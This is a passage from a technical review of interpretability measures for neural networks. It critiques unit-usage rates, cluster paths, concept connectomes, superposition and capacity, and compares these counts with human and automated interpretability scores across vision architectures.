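| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 → 14 | 65.6 → 71.0 | 34.4 → 31.5 |

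The larger model is more accurate in every family, so its MUI should always be lower. It is slightly lower in three families and much higher in the other two. Cao and colleagues describe these results as basically consistent with their claims, which seems to overstate the agreement.

The version based on sparse autoencoders needs a trained autoencoder for every layer, so Cao and colleagues could compare only two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. Gemma2 was more accurate and had a lower MUI on most benchmarks, but two models are too few to test whether the relationship is logarithmic, because a logarithmic curve can be fitted to any two points.

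### Paths made of clusters

The concept paths that Hu and colleagues learned with masks are lists of units. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, describe an image's route through a network without selecting any units. They run many images through the network and, in each chosen layer, group images with similar activations into clusters. A new image belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre in each layer. An image in cluster 2 in the first chosen layer, cluster 5 in the next and cluster 1 in the last has the path 2 → 5 → 1.

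Kroeger and Bindschaedler first applied the method to a network with a known flaw. They trained it to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which 90% of cats had a red patch and 90% of dogs had a blue one. The network got 96.5% of such pictures right, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. Of 10,000 images, 4,578 followed one path, and all but two of these had a blue patch. Another 4,572 followed a second path, and all but five of these had a red patch. A person looking at the images on each path would quickly notice the shortcut. However, only the fall in accuracy shows that the network relied on colour, because paths just record which activations occur together. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as correlational, not causal.

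Researchers tested how much of a network's behaviour the paths capture by training a second model to predict the network's answer from the path alone. For a network that recognises five hair types in portraits, the second model matched the network's answer for 81% of images when the last layer had five clusters. Using only the last layer's five clusters gave 71%, so the earlier layers added some information. With 15 clusters in the last layer, the full path gave about 90%, and more clusters brought no further improvement. The remaining 10% or so was lost by replacing a whole pattern of activations with the number of its cluster.

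The largest test used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose four layers and divided their activations into 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 of them (3.6%) occurred. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images, and the 1,000 most common covered 47%.

The images are spread far from evenly over the paths. If all 28,712 paths were equally common, 100 of them would cover only 0.35% of the images. But the paths aren't a very compact description either, since a person who examined the 1,000 most common ones would still miss more than half of the images, and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. The share of possible paths that are used, 3.6%, is hard to interpret without the number of images, because 50,000 images, for example, could follow at most 6.25% of the possible paths. Some concentration would also occur by chance.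 If a few clusters in each layer contain most of the images, paths through those clusters will be common even if the clusters in different layers are unrelated. A fair baseline would shuffle the cluster numbers among the images within each layer and count the paths again.

The number of possible paths can't measure an architecture's interpretability, because the researcher sets it by choosing the layers and the number of clusters in each. With five clusters per layer instead of 20, 20, 20 and 100, the same transformer would have at most 625 paths.

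Paths can also change when the answer doesn't. When the portraits were slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled, only 77% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, although the network still correctly classified 90% of the images it had gotten right before. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. It could also mean that many images lie close to the border between two clusters, so a tiny, harmless change in activation puts them on another path.

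### Linking concepts between layers

A cluster path assigns a whole image to one cluster per layer, even if the image shows a bird, a branch and the sky. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead divides images into parts and measures how the parts found in one layer affect those found in a later one.

For each class, Kowal and colleagues take 50 images and divide each one into regions of similar activation. They start from the last chosen layer and divide every region further in the layer before it. They then run the regions through the network separately and group those with similar average activations. Each group is a concept, represented by the average activation of its regions across all the layer's units. They don't need a list of concepts in advance, so the number of concepts is a result of the analysis.

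To measure the link between an earlier and a later concept, they train a linear probe to distinguish regions of the earlier concept from random images. The probe's weights give a direction in the earlier layer along which the concept becomes stronger. For each region x of the later concept, they calculate whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is

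link = (number of regions x that move closer) / (number of regions of the later concept).

If 45 of 50 regions move closer to the centre, the link is 0.9. (The printed formula counts regions that move away from the centre, but the accompanying explanation shows that this is a sign error.) A random direction would give about 0.5, and Kowal and colleagues keep only links that differ significantly from this.

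The measure shows how consistently one concept pushes towards another, but not how strongly. A tiny effect on every region gives a link of 1, while a large effect on 60% of regions gives 0.6. Averages are also hard to interpret. The first of four chosen layers in ResNet50 has an average link of 0.41, which could mean that most links are weak, or that some earlier concepts push towards later ones and others push away.

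Kowal and colleagues compared three convolutional networks (ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV3) with two transformers (ViT-B and MViT), using four layers of each and 50 ImageNet classes. In all five, the early layers had many weakly linked concepts and the late layers had few strongly linked ones. ResNet50 had about 10 concepts per class in the first of the four layers and 3 in the last. The number of links per concept fell steadily with depth in the convolutional networks but stayed about the same in the transformers until the last layer.

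In the last layer, link strength varied more in the transformers. Kowal and colleagues think this shows that transformers are better at distinguishing important concepts from unimportant ones, which might explain their higher accuracy. They didn't test this explanation.

Some of the common pattern may come from the method. Each region of a late layer becomes one or more regions in the layer before, so the early layers have more regions to form concepts from. When Kowal and colleagues included all layers of three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, close to the limit of 25 they had set for the grouping. In the last layer, it fell to about two, usually the object and its background. But the technique used to set the number of regions can't give fewer than two, so this number may also reflect the method more than the networks.

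This objection applies less to the differences between convolutional networks and transformers, because the method was the same for both. Training could still explain some of them, though. Kowal and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture, and the average link in the last layer was 0.92 after ordinary training on ImageNet and 0.63 after training on images with captions.

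They also checked that the concepts matter to the network by subtracting a multiple of one concept's average activation in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted a random direction. This is better evidence than showing that the units are active. However, a concept's average activation also contains whatever is common to most images, and subtracting that might lower accuracy on any class. Subtracting concepts that belong to unrelated classes would have been a stricter comparison.

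Two later methods trace concepts through individual units. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from neurons whose activation on an image ranks in the top 1% across all images and follows their connections from layer to layer. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) links two concepts from a fixed list when their scores in filters of neighbouring layers rise and fall together across images.

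### Active without effect

Researchers who count active units define "active" differently. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) counts a neuron in a language model every time its activation is above zero. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) counts neurons only while the model writes its output, because prompt length would otherwise distort the result.

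Many active neurons have little effect on a model's performance. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) reports that language models performed almost as well without the 70% of neurons that had the lowest activations for each token. When neurons were ranked instead by the size of their output, which is the activation multiplied by the length of the neuron's output weight vector v, the models could do without 80%.

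An invented example shows why the measures differ. The last column is a neuron's direct contribution to the score of the token the model outputs.

| Neuron | Activation | Length of v | Size of output | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If we select only one neuron, we choose A when ranking by activation, B when ranking by size of output and C when ranking by contribution. Neuron A is very active but adds little to the running total. Neuron B adds a lot, but in a direction that doesn't affect this token's score.

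Even a high direct contribution doesn't guarantee an effect, because the probabilities a language model computes from its scores depend only on the differences between them. If a neuron raises the score of every token by 2, including "Paris", it makes a large contribution under the rule of Cao and colleagues but leaves every probability unchanged. Conversely, B may have an important effect that the rule doesn't count, through later layers that use its output.

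*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) avoids these problems by counting a neuron as activated only if removing it changes the model's final representation of the text by more than a set amount. Testing neurons one at a time is slow, so the paper uses a method that handles many in parallel. Like any test that removes single units, this definition can miss a neuron if others compensate for its removal.

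Cao and colleagues tested their selection by removing the chosen neurons together from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell much faster than when they removed the same number of random neurons. Removing the neurons chosen on GSM8K also harmed performance on maths questions more than on science questions, so the selection is at least partly specific to the task. But random neurons are a weak baseline if most neurons have little effect on any given token. Testing whether contribution identifies useful neurons better than activity does would require comparing the chosen neurons with equally active neurons that contribute little.

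## Theory of shared, rotated and duplicated units

A count of units could mislead even if researchers agreed on a rule for when a concept uses a unit and that rule never made a mistake. Concepts can share units and remain easy to tell apart, a layer can hold the same information along different axes, and a wide layer can contain copies or spare units that add nothing to what it computes. Small examples are enough to work out how much each of these changes the count.

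### Ten concepts in five neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of ten numbers into a layer of five neurons and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for a concept and is zero when the concept is absent. The training loss weighted some concepts more heavily than others.

When every concept was present in at least half of the inputs, each neuron represented one concept, and the network did not represent the other five. When each concept was present in at most 4% of the inputs, the network represented every concept with a pair of neurons. The architecture and width were the same in both cases, but the usage rate of the represented concepts rose from 20% to 40%, and the average number of concepts per neuron rose from one to four.

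Five neurons form ten pairs, so each of ten concepts can have its own pair. Suppose one concept is present, setting both of its neurons to 1 and leaving the others at 0. For each concept, the next layer adds the activations of its two neurons, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The concept that is present gets 2 − 1 = 1. Six others share one neuron with it and get 1 − 1 = 0. The remaining three share none, so they get 0 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. The next layer can therefore separate all ten concepts, even though each neuron is used for four of them.

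This stops working when concepts occur together. If one concept uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, and the next layer also detects the four absent concepts that use other pairs of these neurons. With ten independent concepts, each present in 4% of inputs, only about 6% of inputs contain two or more. If each is present in half of the inputs, 99% do. Sharing neurons is therefore useful only when concepts are rare.

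Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the best one. They say it is unclear how much of their results carries over to real models. Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that together identified "social security", which is a plausible case of superposition in a real model.

Shared neurons alone don't prove superposition, though. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 with the highest activations for each class of text. For the two classes of IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the selections overlap by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But many of the shared neurons may respond to film reviews in general, which would be a single concept.

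### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the sharing that a usage rate leaves out. They use capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a layer gives to a concept. (A layer of 512 units has 512 dimensions, because it takes 512 numbers to describe its state.) Let W_i be the list of weights with which concept i feeds into the units. With the same product of two lists as in the MUI,

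capacity of concept i = (W_i · W_i)² / (sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all concepts j, including i itself).

The numerator reflects how strongly the layer represents the concept, and the denominator adds the interference from other concepts. A concept without interference has a capacity of 1, and one that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "dimensionality".

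In the five-neuron example, W_i · W_i is 2, which gives 4 when squared. Each of the six concepts that share a neuron with concept i contributes 1 to the denominator. The capacity is therefore 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.4, and the ten concepts have a total capacity of 4. The total can never exceed the number of units, which is 5 here. Likewise, 1,000 classes in a layer of 512 units can have at most 0.512 of a dimension each on average, regardless of how they are arranged.

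Concepts can have full capacity even when the usage rate is at its worst, 100%. For example, if two concepts have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two units, both concepts use both units. But the dot product of their weights is 1 − 1 = 0, so neither concept interferes with the other, and each has a capacity of 1. As long as the units can take negative values, the next layer can recover the first concept from the sum of the two activations and the second from their difference.

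Scherlis and colleagues also calculated how a network should divide its capacity, using a small model tasked with computing a weighted sum of squares. With three units and six equally important concepts, each concept gets half a dimension. If one concept is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others, it gets a whole dimension. Concepts share dimensions only if their values have heavier tails than a bell curve, as they do when the concepts are usually absent.

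They found more sharing in some architectures than in others. This supports the idea that architecture affects how readable a network's units are, but it doesn't make the usage rate a good measure of that effect. Capacity would be a better measure in principle, but its formula needs the weights of every concept a layer represents, and nobody has those weights for a real network.

### The same information along other axes

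The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are a rotated version of a simpler arrangement in which each concept has one unit. Scherlis and colleagues distinguish this rotation from superposition. Both make single units respond to several concepts, but rotation does so even when there are enough dimensions for all the concepts.

Suppose "dog" sets the first of two units to 1 and "car" sets the second to 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, "dog" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "car" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Each concept now uses both units, so the usage rate rises from 50% to 100%. We then adjust the next layer's weights to recover "dog" by adding the two units and multiplying by 0.71, and "car" by subtracting the first unit from the second and multiplying by 0.71.

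| Input | Original units | Rotated units | Dog, car as recovered | Dog, car if negative values first become zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Car | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a nonlinear step in between, the adjusted network computes exactly what the original did. In the last column, the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the rotated units. Its output for a picture of a car then no longer distinguishes between a dog and a car. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on which axes the units are.

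Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such an elementwise function has a privileged basis, meaning that its unit axes are special. The channels of convolutional networks and the neurons in the fully connected parts of transformers have a privileged basis. Word embeddings and the running total that passes through a transformer do not, because one could rotate them at random, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different units. ResNet50 also keeps a running total, but it applies a ReLU after every addition, so its channel axes are special.

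A usage rate for a transformer's running total therefore depends largely on an arbitrary choice of axes. This affects the study by Antverg and Belinkov, who treated each number in BERT's word representations as a neuron. BERT also rescales each number separately, so those axes aren't completely arbitrary, but there is much less reason to expect concepts to line up with them.

Special axes favour the alignment of concepts with units but don't guarantee it. The rotation experiments with AlexNet show that alignment occurs, and Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, show that it is incomplete. They took an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, grouped images by their activations and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most strongly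 activating images are to one another. On average, 256 such directions scored higher than the layer's 256 channels.

However, the same gap appeared in an untrained network, so it can't come entirely from concepts that the network learned to spread over several units. Training did change what the images that activated a unit or direction had in common. Colour best predicted which images these would be before training, while class labels became more useful afterwards.

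### A graded count

Most counts need a cut that turns weights into a yes or no for each unit. The participation ratio avoids this. If a concept has the weights w₁ to w_N in a layer of N units,

participation ratio = (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)² / (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + w_N⁴).

For the weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the squares add up to 1.5 and the fourth powers to 1.125. The ratio of the first sum squared to the second is 2.25 / 1.125, so the concept uses 2.0 units. Counting every weight above zero gives 3 units, and counting only weights above 0.5 gives 1. When k weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k.

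Small changes in the weights change the ratio only slightly. If the second weight rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the ratio rises from 2.00 to 2.02, whereas the count of weights above 0.5 jumps from 1 to 2. Hu and colleagues could have calculated the ratio from their gates before rounding them to zeros and ones, though this would not have made their penalties equally strict.

The participation ratio still depends on the axes. The 45-degree rotation raises it from 1 to 2 for "dog". If we rotate a layer of 512 units at random, a concept that used a single unit will have a ratio of about 171. The ratio also doesn't measure sharing. Every concept in the five-neuron example has a ratio of 2, and would still have 2 if no other concept used either of its neurons.

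### Copies and spare units

Suppose a layer has 512 units and the average concept uses 64 of them, a usage rate of 12.5%. There are two simple ways to double the layer's width without changing what the network computes.

The first is to copy every unit. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) describes the procedure, which comes from a method called Net2Net. The copy gets the same incoming weights as the original, and each outgoing weight is divided by the number of copies. If a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8, it contributes 2.4 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 0.4 contribute 1.2 each, for the same total. The average concept now uses 128 of 1,024 units, so the usage rate is still 12.5%.

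The second is to add 512 units with outgoing weights of zero. No concept uses them, so the average concept uses 64 of 1,024 units and the rate falls to 6.25%.

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) shows that if we assume nothing about the elementwise function, the only ways to widen a layer without changing the network's function are to copy units and split their outgoing weights, or to add units whose outgoing weights cancel out.

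Dividing by the width therefore corrects for copies but not for spare units. The raw count and the participation ratio of a concept both grow when units are copied but don't change when spare units are added. The result also depends on how "use" is defined, because a probe that needs only one unit from each pair of copies would still select 64, and its rate would halve whether the added units were copies or spares.

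Counting directions instead of units can avoid the problem. We can apply the participation ratio to a whole layer by replacing the squared weights with the variances of the layer's activity along its principal components. Copying every unit doubles all the variances, and adding silent units only adds zeros, so neither changes the ratio. But this ratio measures how many directions the layer's activity takes up as a whole, so it doesn't show how many a particular concept uses.

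### What happens when real layers get wider

Some wide layers seem to consist of near-copies. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 randomly chosen neurons out of 512 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it took about 200 out of 1,024.

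A random group of this size could also predict the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise. So the CIFAR-10 layer contains about five groups that carry the same information. Above a critical width, the number of groups grows in proportion to the width. If a concept has units in every group, its raw count should grow in proportion to the width too, and its usage rate should stay roughly constant.

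But the groups appeared only when Doimo and colleagues trained the network until it made no errors on the training images, with a penalty on large weights (weight decay). Without the penalty, the same architecture trained on the same images didn't develop the groups. Whether it is fair to divide by the width can therefore depend on how the network was trained.

The conditions also don't hold for ResNet50, the network that matters most for the 2020 comparison. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet50s of different widths on ImageNet. The widest had 8,192 units in its last layer, four times the usual number, but it still got about 8% of the training images wrong, and even 4,096 units chosen at random, half the layer, couldn't reproduce the rest. So the low usage rate of ResNet50 probably has little to do with copies in its last layer. The layer could still have spare units, because a random half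 would also leave out about half of the units the network needs.

Studies of other networks suggest that the number of distinct units grows more slowly than the width. *Frivolous Units* (2019) looks at units that a network can lose without harm and units whose activity repeats that of others. In trained networks, the number of these units tends to grow faster than the network as a whole. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, used the participation ratio to count active directions in the fully connected parts of language models such as LLaMA and GPT-2. The count grew more slowly than the width, and irregularly. Duplicated units could cause this slow growth, but so could units whose activity hardly varies, and the two have opposite effects on the fairness of a usage rate.

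Developers sometimes copy units on purpose to start training a large model from a small one. *SPARKLING* (2026) explains that two copies with equal outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the extra width is wasted. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves that such copies persist under stated conditions in several common architectures, including ResNets and transformers. *LEMON* (2023) splits the outgoing weights unequally to prevent this. In *Scaling Smart* (2024), however, copied weights started out identical but drifted apart in most layers during training, so something in that training process must have treated the copies differently. Two models of the same design and width could therefore have different usage rates just because one was grown from a smaller model.

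### Concepts as regions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ask how many neurons a concept needs in a sparse autoencoder. They define a concept as a set of inputs, such as all the pictures of poodles. Each neuron also has a set, the inputs that activate it, and the set for a group of neurons (which they call a "unit") is the inputs that activate all of them. A group separates a concept if its set contains exactly the concept's inputs in the data.

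If the inputs are points on a map, a ReLU neuron is active on one side of a straight line. One neuron can separate the poodles only if a line puts all of them on one side and everything else on the other. Several neurons can enclose the poodles together, with each line excluding some of the other inputs. Each of these neurons also responds to many unrelated things, but only poodles activate all of them. The enclosed region can't have dents, so no number of these neurons can separate the poodles from pictures of other dogs scattered among them.

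Groups of neurons can also represent far more concepts than single neurons can. If each concept needs its own set of one or two neurons, 45 neurons provide 45 single-neuron sets and 990 pairs, for a total of 1,035, which is enough for 1,000 classes. This is an upper limit, because the neurons' boundaries may not fit where the concepts lie. The theorems prove what is possible with suitable neurons, but they don't prove that training will find those neurons.

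In experiments with artificial data on a two-dimensional map, one concept had neighbours on all sides. Zhang and colleagues measured the match with the F1-score, which is 1 if a group of neurons picks out exactly the right inputs and falls if it misses some or includes others. The score was 0.405 for the best single neuron and 0.887 for a group of seven. A second concept lay at the edge of the map, where one well-placed neuron could separate it perfectly. But one autoencoder had no such neuron, and the score rose from 0.475 with one neuron to 0.996 with three. A concept may need several neurons because of where it lies or because of which neurons are available, and the number of neurons doesn't show which reason applies.

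The number of neurons in the best group also depended on the autoencoder's settings. Zhang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes and five star ratings of Yelp reviews as concepts. Concepts needed more neurons when more neurons were active per input (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82). Among ReLU autoencoders with similar numbers of active neurons, concepts tended to need fewer neurons in the wider ones, even before dividing by the width.

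The biggest difference was between ReLU and Top-K autoencoders. With ReLU neurons, 13 of the 15 concepts matched best with a group of neurons. Top-K autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring neurons active for each input. For 12 of the 15 concepts, the best match across both kinds was a single Top-K neuron. Top-K autoencoders therefore look much simpler by a count of units, but the count leaves out the many other neurons whose scores help determine whether that single neuron is active.

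## Human judgements and the ranking of architectures

A network is interpretable only if people can understand it, and counting units isn't enough to show that they can. A more direct test is to show people how a unit behaves and check whether they can predict its response to new images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on nine image models. In each trial, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit very strongly, nine that activate it very weakly, and two new images, one of each kind. The participant picks the new image that belongs with the strongly activating ones. Participants don't need to know what a unit is, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

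A correct answer doesn't prove that the participant knows what the unit detects. If a unit responds to feathers, most of its top-activating images show birds, so someone who thinks it responds to beaks will also do well.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units, usually 84 chosen at random from each model. About 30 people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 people took part in total. Quality checks excluded people who failed obvious trials or answered implausibly fast, which left 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses.

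### No gain from scale

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. They also included ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, DenseNet-201, and the transformer ViT-B. One would expect larger models to do better, because they have more units and so less need for superposition.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Accuracy did not improve with thirteen times as many parameters, or with training on 400 million captioned images instead of about one million labelled ones. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

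The study could have missed small differences, though. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. In their pilot, unit scores within a model had a standard deviation of 15 points, so with 84 units per model, the difference between two models' averages is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.

The scores also depend on what participants see. Some participants saw synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as strongly or weakly as possible, instead of photographs. These helped less than photographs in every model tested. With synthetic images, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images scored significantly higher than an ordinary one, although both have the same architecture.

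### Beyond the strongest images

The images in this task come from the 200 that activate a unit most and the 200 that activate it least, out of more than a million. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme new images for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. When the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Accuracy didn't necessarily hold up better for units that people had understood well in the easy task.

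The paper describes this change as slight, but about 12,000 images activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does. A unit might respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to several others. The paper considers this possibility and reports that activations formed a single peak in 15 units. However, those units were from GoogLeNet, which wasn't in the harder test, and a single peak can still contain responses to several things.

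This is a problem for using the easy task to judge concept paths. A mask for "panda" depends on all the training images of pandas, few of which will be among the 200 images that activate a given unit most strongly. People may recognise what activates a unit most without knowing what the unit contributes to the panda path.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether people understand rarely active units better. They measured the share of positions in the feature map where a unit is inactive and the share of images on which it is inactive everywhere. Neither measure was strongly related to how well people understood the unit. A unit that is active for few inputs is therefore not necessarily easier to understand, although low counts of active units are often taken as a good sign.

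### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, therefore replaces the human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of image similarity.

For each new image, they calculate its average similarity to the nine strongly activating images and subtract its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. Let d₁ be the result for the new image that activates the unit strongly and d₂ the result for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

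p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d₁ − d₂)/0.16)).

If the similarities are 0.50 and 0.30 for the first image and 0.35 and 0.40 for the second, d₁ is 0.20, d₂ is −0.05 and p is 0.83. The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, but that would limit p to about 0.65, and the reported scores reach 0.99. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 tasks.

For single units, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with human performance. Even an ideal measure would reach only about 0.82, because of random variation in the human scores. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units among previously untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The 236 participants they recruited did best on the units predicted to be easy, worse on random units and worst on those predicted to be hard.

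For whole-model averages, the correlation is 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison has 14 data points for nine models because two models appear in several versions of the task. If those versions include the harder ones, the scores cover a much wider range, which makes a high correlation more likely.

LPIPS, an older similarity measure, also reaches a correlation of 0.98 for model averages, but only about 0.5 for single units. A measure can therefore match human averages and still be wrong about many of the units. Klindt and colleagues had already compared LPIPS with the human answers for ResNet50. It matched them reasonably well only in the early layers, where it scored up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5).

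### Seventy million units

Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to compare 835 models, which had more than 70 million units in total. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. ResNet-50 ranked above DenseNet-201, which ranked above ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. Models differed mainly in their worst units, and some had a distinct group of units that scored little better than chance.

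More accurate models had lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). In the human study, accuracy made no difference when participants saw photographs, but nine models are too few to rule out a relationship of this strength.

The same pattern appeared within a single network. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, higher than any of the 835 finished models scored. It then fell as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a network may score highly partly because its units detect simple features.

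The score also varies with a layer's position. It starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises through most of the rest and drops again in the last tenth.

Layers that are wide compared with the rest of their network score higher. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation is 0.94, but it is based on the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides the variation within each group. Wide layers also tend to lie deeper in a network, where scores are higher anyway. Zimmermann and colleagues mention this problem and call the result a hint that widening layers could make models more interpretable.

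A smaller experiment does link the number of active units with readability. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of a ResNet50, whose own units had an average score of 0.854. The autoencoders' features scored 0.892 with 233 active at once, 0.916 with 99 and 0.918 with 35. Scores were higher with fewer active features, but going below about 100 brought little further gain. In a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, autoencoders brought no clear improvement.

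### The rankings side by side

In the table, "1st" means the highest value. An asterisk marks the networks in the 2020 comparison by Hu and colleagues: VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and DARTS-Net. The automated ranks cover only the three networks shown.

| Measure and training images | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet | DARTS-Net | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit usage rate, 2020 (ImageNet, Place365) | 1st* | 4th* | 3rd* | 2nd* | – |
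| Variance of path similarity, 2020 (ImageNet, Place365) | 1st* | 4th* | 2nd or 3rd* | 2nd or 3rd* | – |
| Verdict on mixing, 2021 (ImageNet, Place365) | easier to disentangle than DenseNet* | separates classes before the last layer* | severely mixed* | good on ImageNet, poor on Place365* | – |
| Unique concepts, 2017 (ImageNet, Places) | 3rd* | 1st (ResNet-152) | 2nd (DenseNet-161) | – | 4th |
| Unique concepts divided by width, 2017 (ImageNet, Places) | 1st* | below VGG (ResNet-152) | below VGG (DenseNet-161) | – | below VGG |
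| Human score, 2023 (ImageNet) | – | about 80%* | about 80% (DenseNet-201) | – | about 80% |
| Automated score, 2024 (ImageNet) | – | 2nd* | 3rd (DenseNet-201) | – | 1st |

The first three rows compare the same four networks on the same images. Each of the other rows includes at most one of these networks, so the human and automated results shown here neither confirm nor refute the 2020 order. The 835 models do include VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, so comparing their automated scores would be an easy first step.

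Comparing families of networks is less reliable, because a ResNet-152 is three times as deep as a ResNet-50. DenseNet is ahead of ResNet in both 2020 rankings, but ResNet is ahead in unique concepts and in the automated score. The automated order also doesn't fit Hu and colleagues' 2020 explanation that adding a block's output to its input entangles concepts more than concatenation does. GoogLeNet and DenseNet both concatenate, but ResNet-50, which adds, ranks between them in that order.

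The rankings differ most clearly for GoogLeNet. Zhou and colleagues found fewer unique concepts in it than in VGG, DenseNet or ResNet, yet it has the highest automated score of all 835 models. Both results can be right because the first counts different concepts and the second averages the interpretability of individual units. If people can easily see that all 500 units in a layer respond to dogs, the average unit is very interpretable, but the layer has only one unique concept. A layer with 200 concepts and 300 incomprehensible units would have a higher count but a lower average.

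The two measures also relate to accuracy in opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues used activations from the last convolutional layer of various networks to classify images from three other collections. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to classify more accurately, whereas the automated score is lower in more accurate models.

In an AlexNet trained on scenes, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images, roughly one pass through the collection. The ResNet-50's automated score peaked at about that point in its training. Training may therefore increase the number of object detectors while making the average unit harder to understand, although none of the work discussed here has shown both effects in the same network.

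VGG's three first places look like agreement, but all three measures depend on width, and VGG's last convolutional layers are narrow.

The choice of layers also matters. Zhou and colleagues ranked architectures using only the last convolutional layer, while the human study drew units from many layers. For GoogLeNet, the study used only the last layers of its blocks, but for most of the other convolutional networks it included normalization layers, which tend to have lower automated scores than convolutional layers. This may have given GoogLeNet a small advantage in the human study.

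Hu and colleagues tuned the penalty weight by hand for each network. Zhou and colleagues used one cut-off for all networks, and the automated score uses 0.16 throughout, so nobody can adjust either of these measures to suit a particular network.

### What validation would require

To validate the usage rate or the path score, researchers would have to show that it predicts how well people understand a network. They would also have to state in advance whether they expect higher or lower values to predict better understanding, because a low usage rate can be read as a sign of either entanglement or selectivity.

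Four networks are too few to test whether a measure ranks architectures as people do. There are only 24 ways to order them, so a measure unrelated to human judgements would match the human order exactly about 4% of the time. With ten networks, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with 30 networks it has to be above about 0.36.

Accuracy is a serious confounder. On ImageNet, the 2020 ranking of architectures by usage rate is the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Since less accurate models tend to have higher automated interpretability scores, the usage rate could appear to predict interpretability merely because it falls as accuracy rises.

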